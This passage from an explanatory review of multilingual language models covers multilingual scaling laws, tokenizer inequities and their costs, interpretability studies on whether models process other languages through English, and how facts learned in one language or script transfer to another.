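loss = *L* + *A* · *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^β

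*K* is the number of languages, *D* is now the number of tokens per language, and *L* is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so the penalty for a small model grows with the number of languages and is 54% higher with 50 languages than with one. The exponent −0.04 is negative, so each language needs a little less text when trained with others, and the penalty for too little text is 14% lower with 50 languages than with one.

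The curse is weaker in larger models because the size penalty shrinks as *N* grows. Interference between languages also weakens with size. English slowed the learning of Chinese in small models, but scores for such pairs moved towards zero in larger ones. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models have, so the curse is probably mild in those and more noticeable in the small models that people run cheaply or on their own devices.

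Longpre and Ebrahimi turn the formula into a rule for developers. To double the number of languages without losing quality in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 83% as much per language. Computation grows with the product of model size and text, so it rises by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96. Training two separate models, each for half of the languages, would take twice the original computation. By this measure, a joint model saves only about 2%, because what the languages gain from each other barely outweighs the extra capacity they need.

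The rule also assumes that equal amounts of text are available in every language, which isn't true. A developer who wants 42 billion tokens of Swahili from this corpus would have to repeat all its Swahili text about 55 times, so a low-resource language needs the other languages much more than the rule suggests. Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model from scratch on one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual model on it. Training from scratch gave better results only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. For Swahili, even the lower figure would mean repeating the text almost 190 times, so starting from a multilingual model is the only sensible choice.

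All of these results concern prediction loss, which is a poor guide to reasoning. In the Swahili problem about Asha's oranges, predicting *machungwa* ("oranges") counts as much as predicting the answer, 15. A model can lower its Swahili loss a good deal by learning common phrases and still be unable to subtract. It can also learn subtraction from English and apply it in Swahili while its loss on ordinary Swahili web pages hardly changes. So a lot of useful reasoning can transfer even when the transfer score is near zero. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that low loss doesn't guarantee good performance on tasks, especially in low-resource languages.

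### Why the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages

Most developers build their tokenizers with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and the usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a Telugu character. The word "orange" is 6 bytes long and its Telugu equivalent, నారింజ, is 18. The algorithm starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds the combined pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, typically between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

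Because the algorithm always merges the most frequent pair, languages with the most text in the sample get the most tokens. In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) sampled one million sentences from eleven languages in proportion to each language's share of a web corpus. The sample contained 604,793 sentences in English, 1,349 in Burmese and 236 in Lao. With such a sample, common English words soon become single tokens, while most Lao words remain in small pieces.

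In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Burmese took 11.7 times as many tokens as English. Even for models that read single bytes or characters instead of using a learned vocabulary, token counts differed more than fourfold between some languages because the encoding is uneven.

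The share of text in the sample explains only part of the difference. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for a single language, so languages did not compete for vocabulary. They gave each of the 97 languages the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, but the number of tokens for the same sentences still varied widely. One cause is that most tokenizers cannot form a token that crosses a space, so languages with more spaces per sentence need more tokens. The differences shrank when they let tokens cross spaces or gave some languages a larger vocabulary than others. Enlarging every vocabulary by the same amount lowered the token counts but didn't make them more equal.

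*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens for the same 2,009 sentences in the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language takes for every English token on the same tokenizer. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 use the GPT-4o tokenizer, and DeepSeek's V4 models have the same vocabulary as V3. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

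| Language | Script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 4.36 | 1.66 | 2.37 | 1.53 |
| Mizo | Latin | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 1.46 |
| Odia | Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

OpenAI doubled the size of its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Telugu's token count fell from about eight times the English count to about twice. Santali's count relative to English became slightly worse. Its script, Ol Chiki, is rare on the web, and a larger vocabulary doesn't help a language if none of the new tokens are for that language. Developers can lower these counts by design, as Sarvam did with a tokenizer that brings both Santali and Odia below twice the English count.

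People in India often type their languages in Latin letters, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the script from that of the language. Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens for 10,000 Telugu texts in both Telugu and Latin script. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version took a quarter as many tokens as the original, so the script caused most of the extra tokens Telugu needed there. The Latin version took 90% as many tokens as the original on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and more than the original on Sarvam's. Mizo is normally written in Latin script but still takes nearly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the table, probably because the web contains little Mizo.

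Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, reports that GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.54 times as many tokens per word for Swahili as for English, 1.85 times for Yoruba, 7.36 times for Amharic and 8.92 times for N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related languages of West Africa. However, words in different languages don't carry the same amount of meaning. *Anampa* is one word in Swahili and three in English ("she gives him"). The problem about Asha's oranges has 21 words in English and 17 in Swahili, counting numbers as words, so if Somide's ratio held for it, the Swahili version would take only about 1.25 times as many tokens. The ratios probably overstate the difference in token counts most for languages such as Zulu, which build long words out of many parts. They are still useful for comparing tokenizers on the same language. With Google's Gemma 4, the ratio for Amharic falls to 2.47, but the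 ratio for N'Ko is still 8.73.

*M-GATE* (2026) compares languages by tokens per character, which is misleading because one Chinese character carries much more meaning than one Latin letter. Its comparison of tokenizers on the same language avoids this problem. The same Khmer text can take about six times as many tokens with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

### Price, memory and room to reason

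Companies that sell access to models usually charge per token, so a language that takes twice as many tokens costs twice as much for the same text. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) documented this for 22 languages. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about $600 in English, $1,160 in Telugu and $3,000 in Odia. This assumes that the whole conversation is in the user's language. Many companies also send long English instructions with every conversation, which would narrow the relative difference. The choice of model matters even more. On Sarvam-105B, the same service would cost about $54 in Odia, less than a tenth of the English price on GPT-4o.

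A model can also read less text at once in languages that need more tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 128,000-token limit holds about half as much text in Telugu as in English, and about a fifth as much in Odia. Answers in these languages take longer too, because a model produces them one token at a time.

The same arithmetic applies to a reasoning model's trace if the model writes it in the user's language. If a developer limits the trace to 32,000 tokens, a Telugu trace with DeepSeek's tokenizer has room for about as much reasoning as 8,500 tokens of English. The model may then run out of space before it reaches an answer that it would have found in English. English-pivot reasoning avoids nearly all of this overhead, since only the question and the final answer are in Telugu. The extra tokens do have some benefit, because a model does some computation for every token it writes. Arnett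 and colleagues point out that packing too much text into each token might leave the model less computation for each step.

Training on the same text also takes more computation when the tokenizer splits it into more tokens. A developer who reserves a fixed number of training tokens for Telugu gets fewer Telugu sentences if the tokenizer splits them finely. Developers usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that a language with twice as many tokens takes four times as much computation to train on, because some of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. This would be true if each text went through the model in one piece. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same text with two different tokenizers, training took 4.4 times as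 long with the one that produced 3.7 times as many tokens.

### What remains when token counts are equal

*The Token Tax* compared ten models on five subjects and found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per word. But these languages also tend to have little training text, so the correlation alone can't separate the two causes. To do that, researchers need to train models on the same text with different tokenizers.

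*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes one rule of the standard algorithm. At each step, it finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content and merges the most frequent pair in that language. This reduced inequality between languages by up to 89%, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens. On twelve multilingual tests, models with this tokenizer did about as well as models with the standard one, but not systematically better.

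Lee and colleagues then compared several tokenizers in a stricter experiment. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 million sentences in eleven languages, with English making up 89.7%. The ordinary tokenizer used on average 1.73 times as many tokens for the other languages as for English, compared with 1.24 times for the parity-aware tokenizer and 1.23 times for a third tokenizer, MYTE. MYTE gives short codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. *Anampa* has four of them: *a* for "she", *na* for the present tense, *m* for "him" and *pa* for "give". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on XCOPA, a test in which a model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event, so guessing gives 50%.

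| Language | Ordinary | Parity-aware | MYTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.6 | 71.4 | 54.4 |
| Vietnamese | 62.8 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| Indonesian | 61.6 | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Thai | 56.2 | 53.4 | 55.0 |
| Tamil | 55.0 | 53.0 | 56.8 |

The fairer token counts did not narrow the gap. English was 16.6 points ahead of Tamil with the ordinary tokenizer and 18.4 with the parity-aware one. With MYTE, English and Tamil scored nearly the same, but only because English fell almost to the level of guessing. On a Burmese test of choosing the right ending for a story, models with all three tokenizers scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

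Equal token counts didn't help Burmese because it supplied only about 35,000 of the 100 million training sentences, and no tokenizer can make up for missing text. The experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit. XCOPA has 500 questions per language, so chance alone can move a score by about four points, and these small models were barely better than guessing in several languages. None of the tests involved long calculations, where the number of tokens might matter most. Lee and colleagues have therefore shown only that equal token counts don't help when a language has almost no training text. The effect could be different for a language such as Hindi, which has a reasonable amount.

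Scores from larger models also suggest that token counts matter less than training text. On MMLU-ProX, where both models reasoned before answering, Qwen3-235B scored 2.8 points lower in Telugu than in English, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.6 points lower. Yet Qwen's tokenizer uses about 7 times as many tokens for Telugu as for English, and DeepSeek's uses 3.8 times as many. (Arimbur and colleagues measured Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary Qwen3 kept almost unchanged.) GPT-4.1 scored 37 points lower in Wolof than in English and 14 points lower in Telugu, although its tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Wolof, which is written in the Latin script and takes about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English.

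*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring token cost and reasoning separately. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* gives tokenization more weight. It argues that how well a tokenizer splits words, apart from how many tokens it produces, explains a substantial share of the differences between languages. Splitting *anampa* into *a*, *na*, *m* and *pa* lets the model reuse what it knows about each part. Splitting it into *an* and *ampa* produces fewer tokens but obscures the parts that mark who gives and who receives.

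Current tokenizers rarely cut words at meaningful points. Arimbur and colleagues tested nine of them on Hindi and Marathi words that experts had helped divide into morphemes, and every tokenizer put at least 65% of its cuts inside words in the wrong place. Some evidence suggests that better cuts help. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, MYTE did best on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 41.0% in Thai against 36.4% for the ordinary tokenizer and 33.3% for guessing. But the MYTE model took more than four times as long to train and did much worse in English on XCOPA.

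## Whether models process every language through English

A common guess is that a model trained mostly on English answers a Swahili question by translating it into English internally, solving it there and translating the answer back. If so, when the model solves a problem in English but fails it in Swahili, the error is in one of the translations rather than in its reasoning. Researchers have tested this guess by decoding the network's intermediate results and by changing them.

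### Decoding the middle layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80. For each token of the text, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it:

state after layer *j* = state after layer *j* − 1 + output of layer *j*

The output of a layer depends on the current token's state and those of all earlier tokens, so the last token's state gradually gathers what the model needs to predict the next one. After the last layer, the model multiplies this state by a matrix *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

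*p*(next token) = softmax(*U* · final state)

The hidden state has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can multiply it by *U* after any layer. This method, known as the logit lens, dates from 2020. The researcher gives the model a prompt, multiplies the last token's state after layer 1 by *U*, and notes the most probable tokens. Repeating this for each later layer shows what the model would have written if the network had stopped there.

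Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was mostly English and only 0.13% Chinese. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, *fleur* ("flower"), with the translation left blank, so the correct next token was 花. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so the lens gave the probability of each version directly.

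In Llama-2-70B, the last token's state went through three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave nearly random tokens, with the probability spread about as widely as over 16,000 equally likely choices. In layers 41 to 70, the spread shrank to the equivalent of two to four choices, and the English word, "flower" in this example, was the most probable. Chinese overtook English only in the last ten layers. The same thing happened when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. The English phase was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, especially in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer plays a part, because all of their Chinese words were single tokens but only 13% of the Russian ones were. The English phase seems shorter when a language has its own tokens.

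Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" rather than translating into English. They suggested that the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one in this space because the English word appears far more often in the model's training data. They also measured how far each hidden state pointed towards any output tokens. This measure stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of what the middle layers held had no direct bearing on the next word.

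Translating single words is an artificial task, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared first in the lens. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared first as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words *du* and *le* did not appear first in English. The Mandarin figures are the clearest because Mandarin shares no spellings with English, whereas *water* could be either Dutch or English. In Mandarin, 71% of Gemma-2-27B's words appeared first in English, compared with 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, while Gemma's training text was mainly English.

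Schut and colleagues also changed the models' hidden states using steering vectors. For example, subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the state for "love" gives a vector that, when added while the model writes, makes the text more likely to be about love. They built such vectors from sentences in five languages, and the English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in French or Mandarin. If models stored concepts in a language-neutral form, vectors from any language should work about equally well, so Schut and colleagues concluded that models make their main choices in a space centred on English. But the English vectors could also work better simply because models have seen far more English and so represent the same concepts more cleanly in English.

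### Swapping the concept and the language separately

The logit lens shows which words a hidden state resembles, but not whether the model uses that state to produce its answer. Activation patching tests this by copying a state from one run of the model into another and checking how the output changes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama-2-7B two prompts, one asking for the Italian translation of the German word for "book" and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the last token's state from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model complete it.

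| Layer of the copied state | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

Copying an early state had no effect. The copied state carried the output language from layer 12 and also the word to translate from about layer 17, so the model determined the language before the concept.

This result doesn't prove that the concept is independent of language, because the model might still store "book in German" as a single unit that it cannot take apart. Dumas and colleagues separated the two possibilities by averaging. Suppose that a state is a sum of two parts:

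state("book" in German) = concept(book) + language(German)

Researchers averaged a model's internal states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then put the average in place of the state for "lemon" in another prompt. The model wrote "book" in Chinese with a higher probability than when they used the state from a single language. This result fits the idea that the model represents a concept separately from its language, since averaging over several languages would then keep the concept intact and blur only the language. If the two were inseparable, the model couldn't use the average.

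One of the five languages was Chinese, which was also the output language, and this may explain part of the improvement. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. The model wrote dictionary definitions in French from averaged states, none of which came from French, and the definitions were about as good as those it wrote when asked normally. Five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, behaved the same way in the translation test. All of these concepts were simple, and most were things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that exist in only one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

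Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, and published the results in 2025 in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as the idea of smallness or the start of a French quotation. They then traced how these features influenced each other and the model's next word when it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

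In English, French and Chinese, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. A separate set of features recorded the language of the prompt and selected "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, the "small" features with "hot" features, and the features for one language with those for another. Each swap changed only the intended part of the answer. The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese.

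Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the diagrams, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. The "synonym" features also had to be raised to six times their normal strength, so the diagrams probably leave out some of what the model does. When the researchers compared the features active on translations of the same paragraphs, they found that the languages shared few features in the first and last layers and many in the middle layers. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

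English still had a special role. The shared features for largeness connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which needed extra language-specific features. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. That would explain why the logit lens, which skips the later layers, tends to produce English words.

### English, no language, or the language of the training text

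Researchers disagree about which language, if any, the middle layers use. Schut and colleagues think it is English, or something very close to it. Dumas and colleagues think models work with concepts that belong to no language. Others think that the middle layers use whichever language dominated the model's pretraining, and that English appears so often only because most developers train mostly on English.

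*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters each, trained on different amounts of Japanese. Llama-2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the models had to produce a Japanese word, Llama-2's middle layers decoded as English, Swallow's as a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's mainly as Japanese.

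The output language mattered too. LLM-jp's middle layers were closer to English when it wrote French and closer to Japanese when it wrote Chinese. Swallow did not fit this pattern in translation, where its middle layers showed more Japanese when the output was French than when it was Chinese. The experiment used only 166 words, but it is enough to show that English has no special status of its own. Results on written reasoning give this some support. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), a later LLM-jp model solved the most MGSM problems when it wrote its steps in Japanese, and two Qwen models from China did at least as well in Chinese as in English.

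Zhong and colleagues also asked models when the school year starts in Japan, where it starts in April. On questions like this, the middle layers first favoured an answer that suited the culture of the internal language, and later layers corrected it. If this correction fails, a model could give an answer that fits the wrong culture.

Even when a model's middle layers decode as English, the model may not be using English. The lens that decodes them can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it gives the nearest word even if the state represents a concept in no particular language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the middle layers of models that process images and sound also decode as English words. A picture of a flower has no language for the model to translate from, so the English word can only be a label for what the state resembles.

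The logit lens is also unreliable on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and suggests that a model may represent the same thing differently in different layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by adjusting each layer's states to resemble those of the last layer. Wendler and colleagues decided against using it because the last layer is already in the output language, so the adjustment could erase the English stage they were looking for.

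Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied both lenses and a third method to the same hidden states. The third method doesn't use words. It compares a state with those the model typically produces for Turkish, French or English text and picks the closest group. On open-ended questions, the plain logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. With Llama-3.1, the logit lens suggested a strong English stage where the third method already favoured the question's language. In the two model families where Bayazit and colleagues could check, the methods also seldom agreed on the main language at any point in pretraining. The third method is biased too, since it learns its groups from text in each language and so tends to recognise the language of the input. No one knows the true internal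 language, so the comparison can't show which method is right, but it does show that whether a model appears to think in English depends partly on the method used.

Patching avoids much of this problem because it measures changes in the output. Qian and Scherrer used it on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026). They looked for sentences that a model translated well for one pair of languages, such as Hindi to English, but badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last token's internal state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied a state from a good run on an unrelated sentence.

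In Gemma, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 16 switched most outputs into English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the copied state made the model write in English but contained nothing useful about the sentence. At layer 17, a state from the matching sentence began to help more than an unrelated one. Qian and Scherrer saw the same jump on a four-option reading test, using questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. With the matching state, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but with an unrelated one it stayed at chance. When the good run was writing a language other than English, the switch usually came much later, at layers 22 to 24. Between close relatives such as Russian and Ukrainian, it hardly happened. The stages came in the same order in the other two models.

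Qian and Scherrer interpret this as the model defaulting to English before it determines the content. Their early switches came from runs meant to produce English, so they show that the output language is set earlier when it is English than when it is another language. They are weaker evidence that a translation into Chinese passes through English. The result also differs from that of Dumas and colleagues, who could switch Llama-2's output to Italian at layer 12, before the concept was in place. Whether language or content comes first may depend on the model and the task.

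Most of this evidence fits an account that combines parts of all three. The middle layers hold concepts that several languages share, these concepts lie closest to the words of the language that dominated pretraining, and the model also answers most easily in that language. The support for this account comes mainly from single words and short answers. There is less evidence on longer reasoning, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*) found that the internal predictions of reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match those for English.

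### What this explains about the gap

If a model's middle layers share concepts between languages, the model has to map a Swahili question to those concepts before it can use what it learned from English text to answer it. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested whether models do worse when they fail to do this. They gave three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the ratio of the probability of the answer options in the question's language to their probability in English. A high ratio suggests that the model is working in a space specific to the question's language, and a low ratio suggests that it is working in the shared space near English.

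Languages with a higher ratio tended to have lower accuracy, and a model's answers in them agreed less with its answers in other languages. On a test of common sense in ten languages, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was −0.9 for all three Qwen models (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). On MMLU in 15 languages, it was between −0.5 and −0.7, although the figure for the largest model could be due to chance. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between the ratio and agreement across languages was weaker, and went from −0.4 for the smallest Qwen model to zero for the largest.

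These are correlations across languages, so a third factor could produce them. The measure may also favour languages that the tokenizer splits finely, because the later pieces of a word are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Those languages usually have less training text. However, Lim and colleagues found some causal evidence, since pushing the small models' hidden states towards English raised their accuracy.

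The smallest Qwen model seems to have applied very little of what it could do in one language to another. It answered about 52% of Belebele questions correctly on average, and of the questions it got right in one language, it also got about 60% right in another. That figure would be about 52% if its answers in the two languages were independent, and some of the difference must come from questions that are easy in every language. Languages with related vocabulary or a common script shared more, and Swahili and Yoruba gained the least. In Gemma-2-9B, the hidden states for most languages came together in the middle layers, but those for Yoruba were among the last to join and remained apart from the rest.

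Larger models relied less on the space near English. In Gemma-2-27B, the answer options in the question's own language were more probable than the English ones from layer 22 onwards, yet the model was more accurate than the smaller ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough parameters to store and retrieve knowledge in each language separately. Anthropic's researchers found the opposite trend in Claude, where the larger model shared more features between languages. The two groups measured different things, so both findings could be true. A large model could share many features between languages and still hold them further from English words. Better models still give inconsistent answers across languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) concludes that the inconsistency has shifted to new tasks and is more common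 for rarer information.

A model can also reach the right concept and then fail to express it. Bafna, Li and Murray (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, gave models words to translate in 108 language pairs and used the logit lens to check whether the right concept had appeared in the middle layers. In a significant share of the wrong answers, the model had found the concept but failed to put it into the target language, especially when that language was low-resource. For example, a model might reach "orange" and still not produce the Swahili *machungwa*. Word translation depends heavily on putting concepts into the target language, so these failures may make up a smaller share of errors in other tasks.

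Failure to put the answer into Swahili at the last step can't explain the low Swahili scores on MGSM, because every answer is a number. The answer to the problem about Asha's oranges is 15 in both Swahili and English, and a model that has worked it out doesn't need a Swahili word to write it. Qwen2.5-7B solves nearly all of these problems in English but few in Swahili, so most of its Swahili failures must happen earlier, when it reads the question or works through the steps.

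## Facts learned in one language and asked for in another

The problem about Asha's oranges contains every number needed to solve it. To answer "How old did Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, turn in 1964?", a model must also recall that Nyerere was born in 1922 before it can subtract to get 42. A wrong answer in Swahili could come from either step. Models store facts like this in their parameters during pretraining, and a model can retrieve one when asked in English but miss it when asked the same question in Swahili.

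### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

To measure this, researchers need facts that a model probably read about in only one language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) takes them from articles that exist in only one of twelve Wikipedias. For example, only the German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Google's Gemini wrote questions from such articles, and human checkers discarded those that tested general knowledge. The team then translated the remaining 384 questions into the other eleven languages. If a model names Meister when asked in German but not in Korean, it has stored the fact but can't retrieve it in Korean.

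When GPT-4o answered a question correctly in the original language, it also answered it correctly in the other languages 67% of the time. The share was 65% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and only 23.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, this share rose little beyond 14 billion parameters, although the total number of correct answers kept growing. The larger models improved mostly by storing more facts, rather than by transferring a larger share of them between languages.

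Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Without help, it answered 34.5% of the questions correctly in both the original language and the language of the test. Suggesting that it use what it knew in other languages raised the score only to 35.3%. Naming the original language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the relevant passage in its original language, the score was 94.3%. The model could nearly always read a passage in one language and answer a question about it in another, so most of its failures came from not retrieving the fact from its own parameters.

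The test cannot rule out that some correct answers come from Korean text, because the training data may mention Meister in Korean even without a Korean article.

### The script barrier

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn investigated which difference between two languages makes a fact learned in one hard to recall in the other. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), they tested five open reasoning models (two sizes of Qwen3, GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo-3.1-32B) on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages. The models almost always wrote their reasoning traces in English, whatever the language of the question.

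German and Japanese differ in script, language family and amount of training text, so a raw comparison of scores can't show which of these matters. Bandarkar and colleagues separated them with a linear formula:

*P*(correct) = *a* + *b* · reading score + *c* · same script + *d* · same family + *e* · same language + model term + source term

The reading score is the model's accuracy on Belebele in the question's language. Belebele supplies the passage, so it tests comprehension without recall. "Same script", "same family" and "same language" are each 1 if the question's language matches the language the fact comes from in that respect, and 0 otherwise. The last two terms account for some models being stronger and questions from some languages being harder.

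When the question's language shared a script with the fact's original language, the chance of a correct answer rose by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the formula included script, neither sharing a language family nor being the same language made a statistically significant difference. By this estimate, a model that reads Indonesian, Spanish and Japanese equally well would correctly answer a question on an Indonesian fact about as often in Spanish as in Indonesian, but 12 points less often in Japanese. A reading score ten points higher on Belebele went with a score about ten points higher on ECLeKTic.

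The ECLeKTic figure is limited evidence about script in general because of the languages tested. Seven of the twelve use the Latin alphabet, and the other five are Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Hebrew. Apart from the characters Japanese shares with Chinese, Latin is the only script used by more than one of the languages. The 12 points may therefore partly reflect something else the Latin-script languages have in common, such as the same names appearing on many of their web pages.

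Next, Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether the models failed to recognise names. The researchers wrote the opening words of each reasoning trace, including the question's key name in its original spelling. A control run used the same opening words without the name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ECLeKTic.

| Model | Different script: control | Different script: with name | Same script: control | Same script: with name |
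|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

Including the original name helped mainly when the two languages used different scripts, but most of the gap remained. For Qwen3-235B, the gap shrank from 6.6 points to 4.1. The translated questions may also account for part of the difference. An obscure name often has no agreed spelling in another script, so a Japanese speaker might not recognise it either, and the original spelling would help in that case too.

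Finally, Bandarkar and colleagues trained two of the models to consider which name a question might refer to. They used Gemini to write questions and English reasoning traces that demonstrate this. The trace for a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out, for example, concludes that the name probably means the video game Zelda. Each model then rewrote the traces in its own style. The researchers checked some of the answers but did not require them to be correct, because they wanted to teach a habit rather than new facts.

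Bandarkar and colleagues report that this training narrowed the gap, with the largest gains on questions that crossed scripts and in low-resource languages. However, after training on 387 examples, Qwen3-30B's overall ECLeKTic score rose only from 18.1% to 18.9%, which could be due to chance. The result supports the idea that models sometimes miss facts they could reach by reasoning differently, but the training recovered few of those facts.

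### Removing and inserting facts during training

Researchers who control the training text know what a model has read and don't have to guess from Wikipedia. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a small English model on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. One of these facts was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, which the model could now learn only from English. The model then had to fill a gap in a Persian sentence by choosing from five plausible candidates, such as five cities.

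The model trained on Persian text with the relevant facts removed chose correctly 32.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on the full Persian text. An English model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. Removing a similar amount of unrelated Persian text did not lower accuracy, so the missing facts caused the drop.

Of the facts that the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. The English model without Persian training scored 27.5%. If 27.5% is the score without any transfer, only about one in six of these facts transferred to Persian. The score was near 27.5% for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and rose to about 50% for those that appeared more than a million times.

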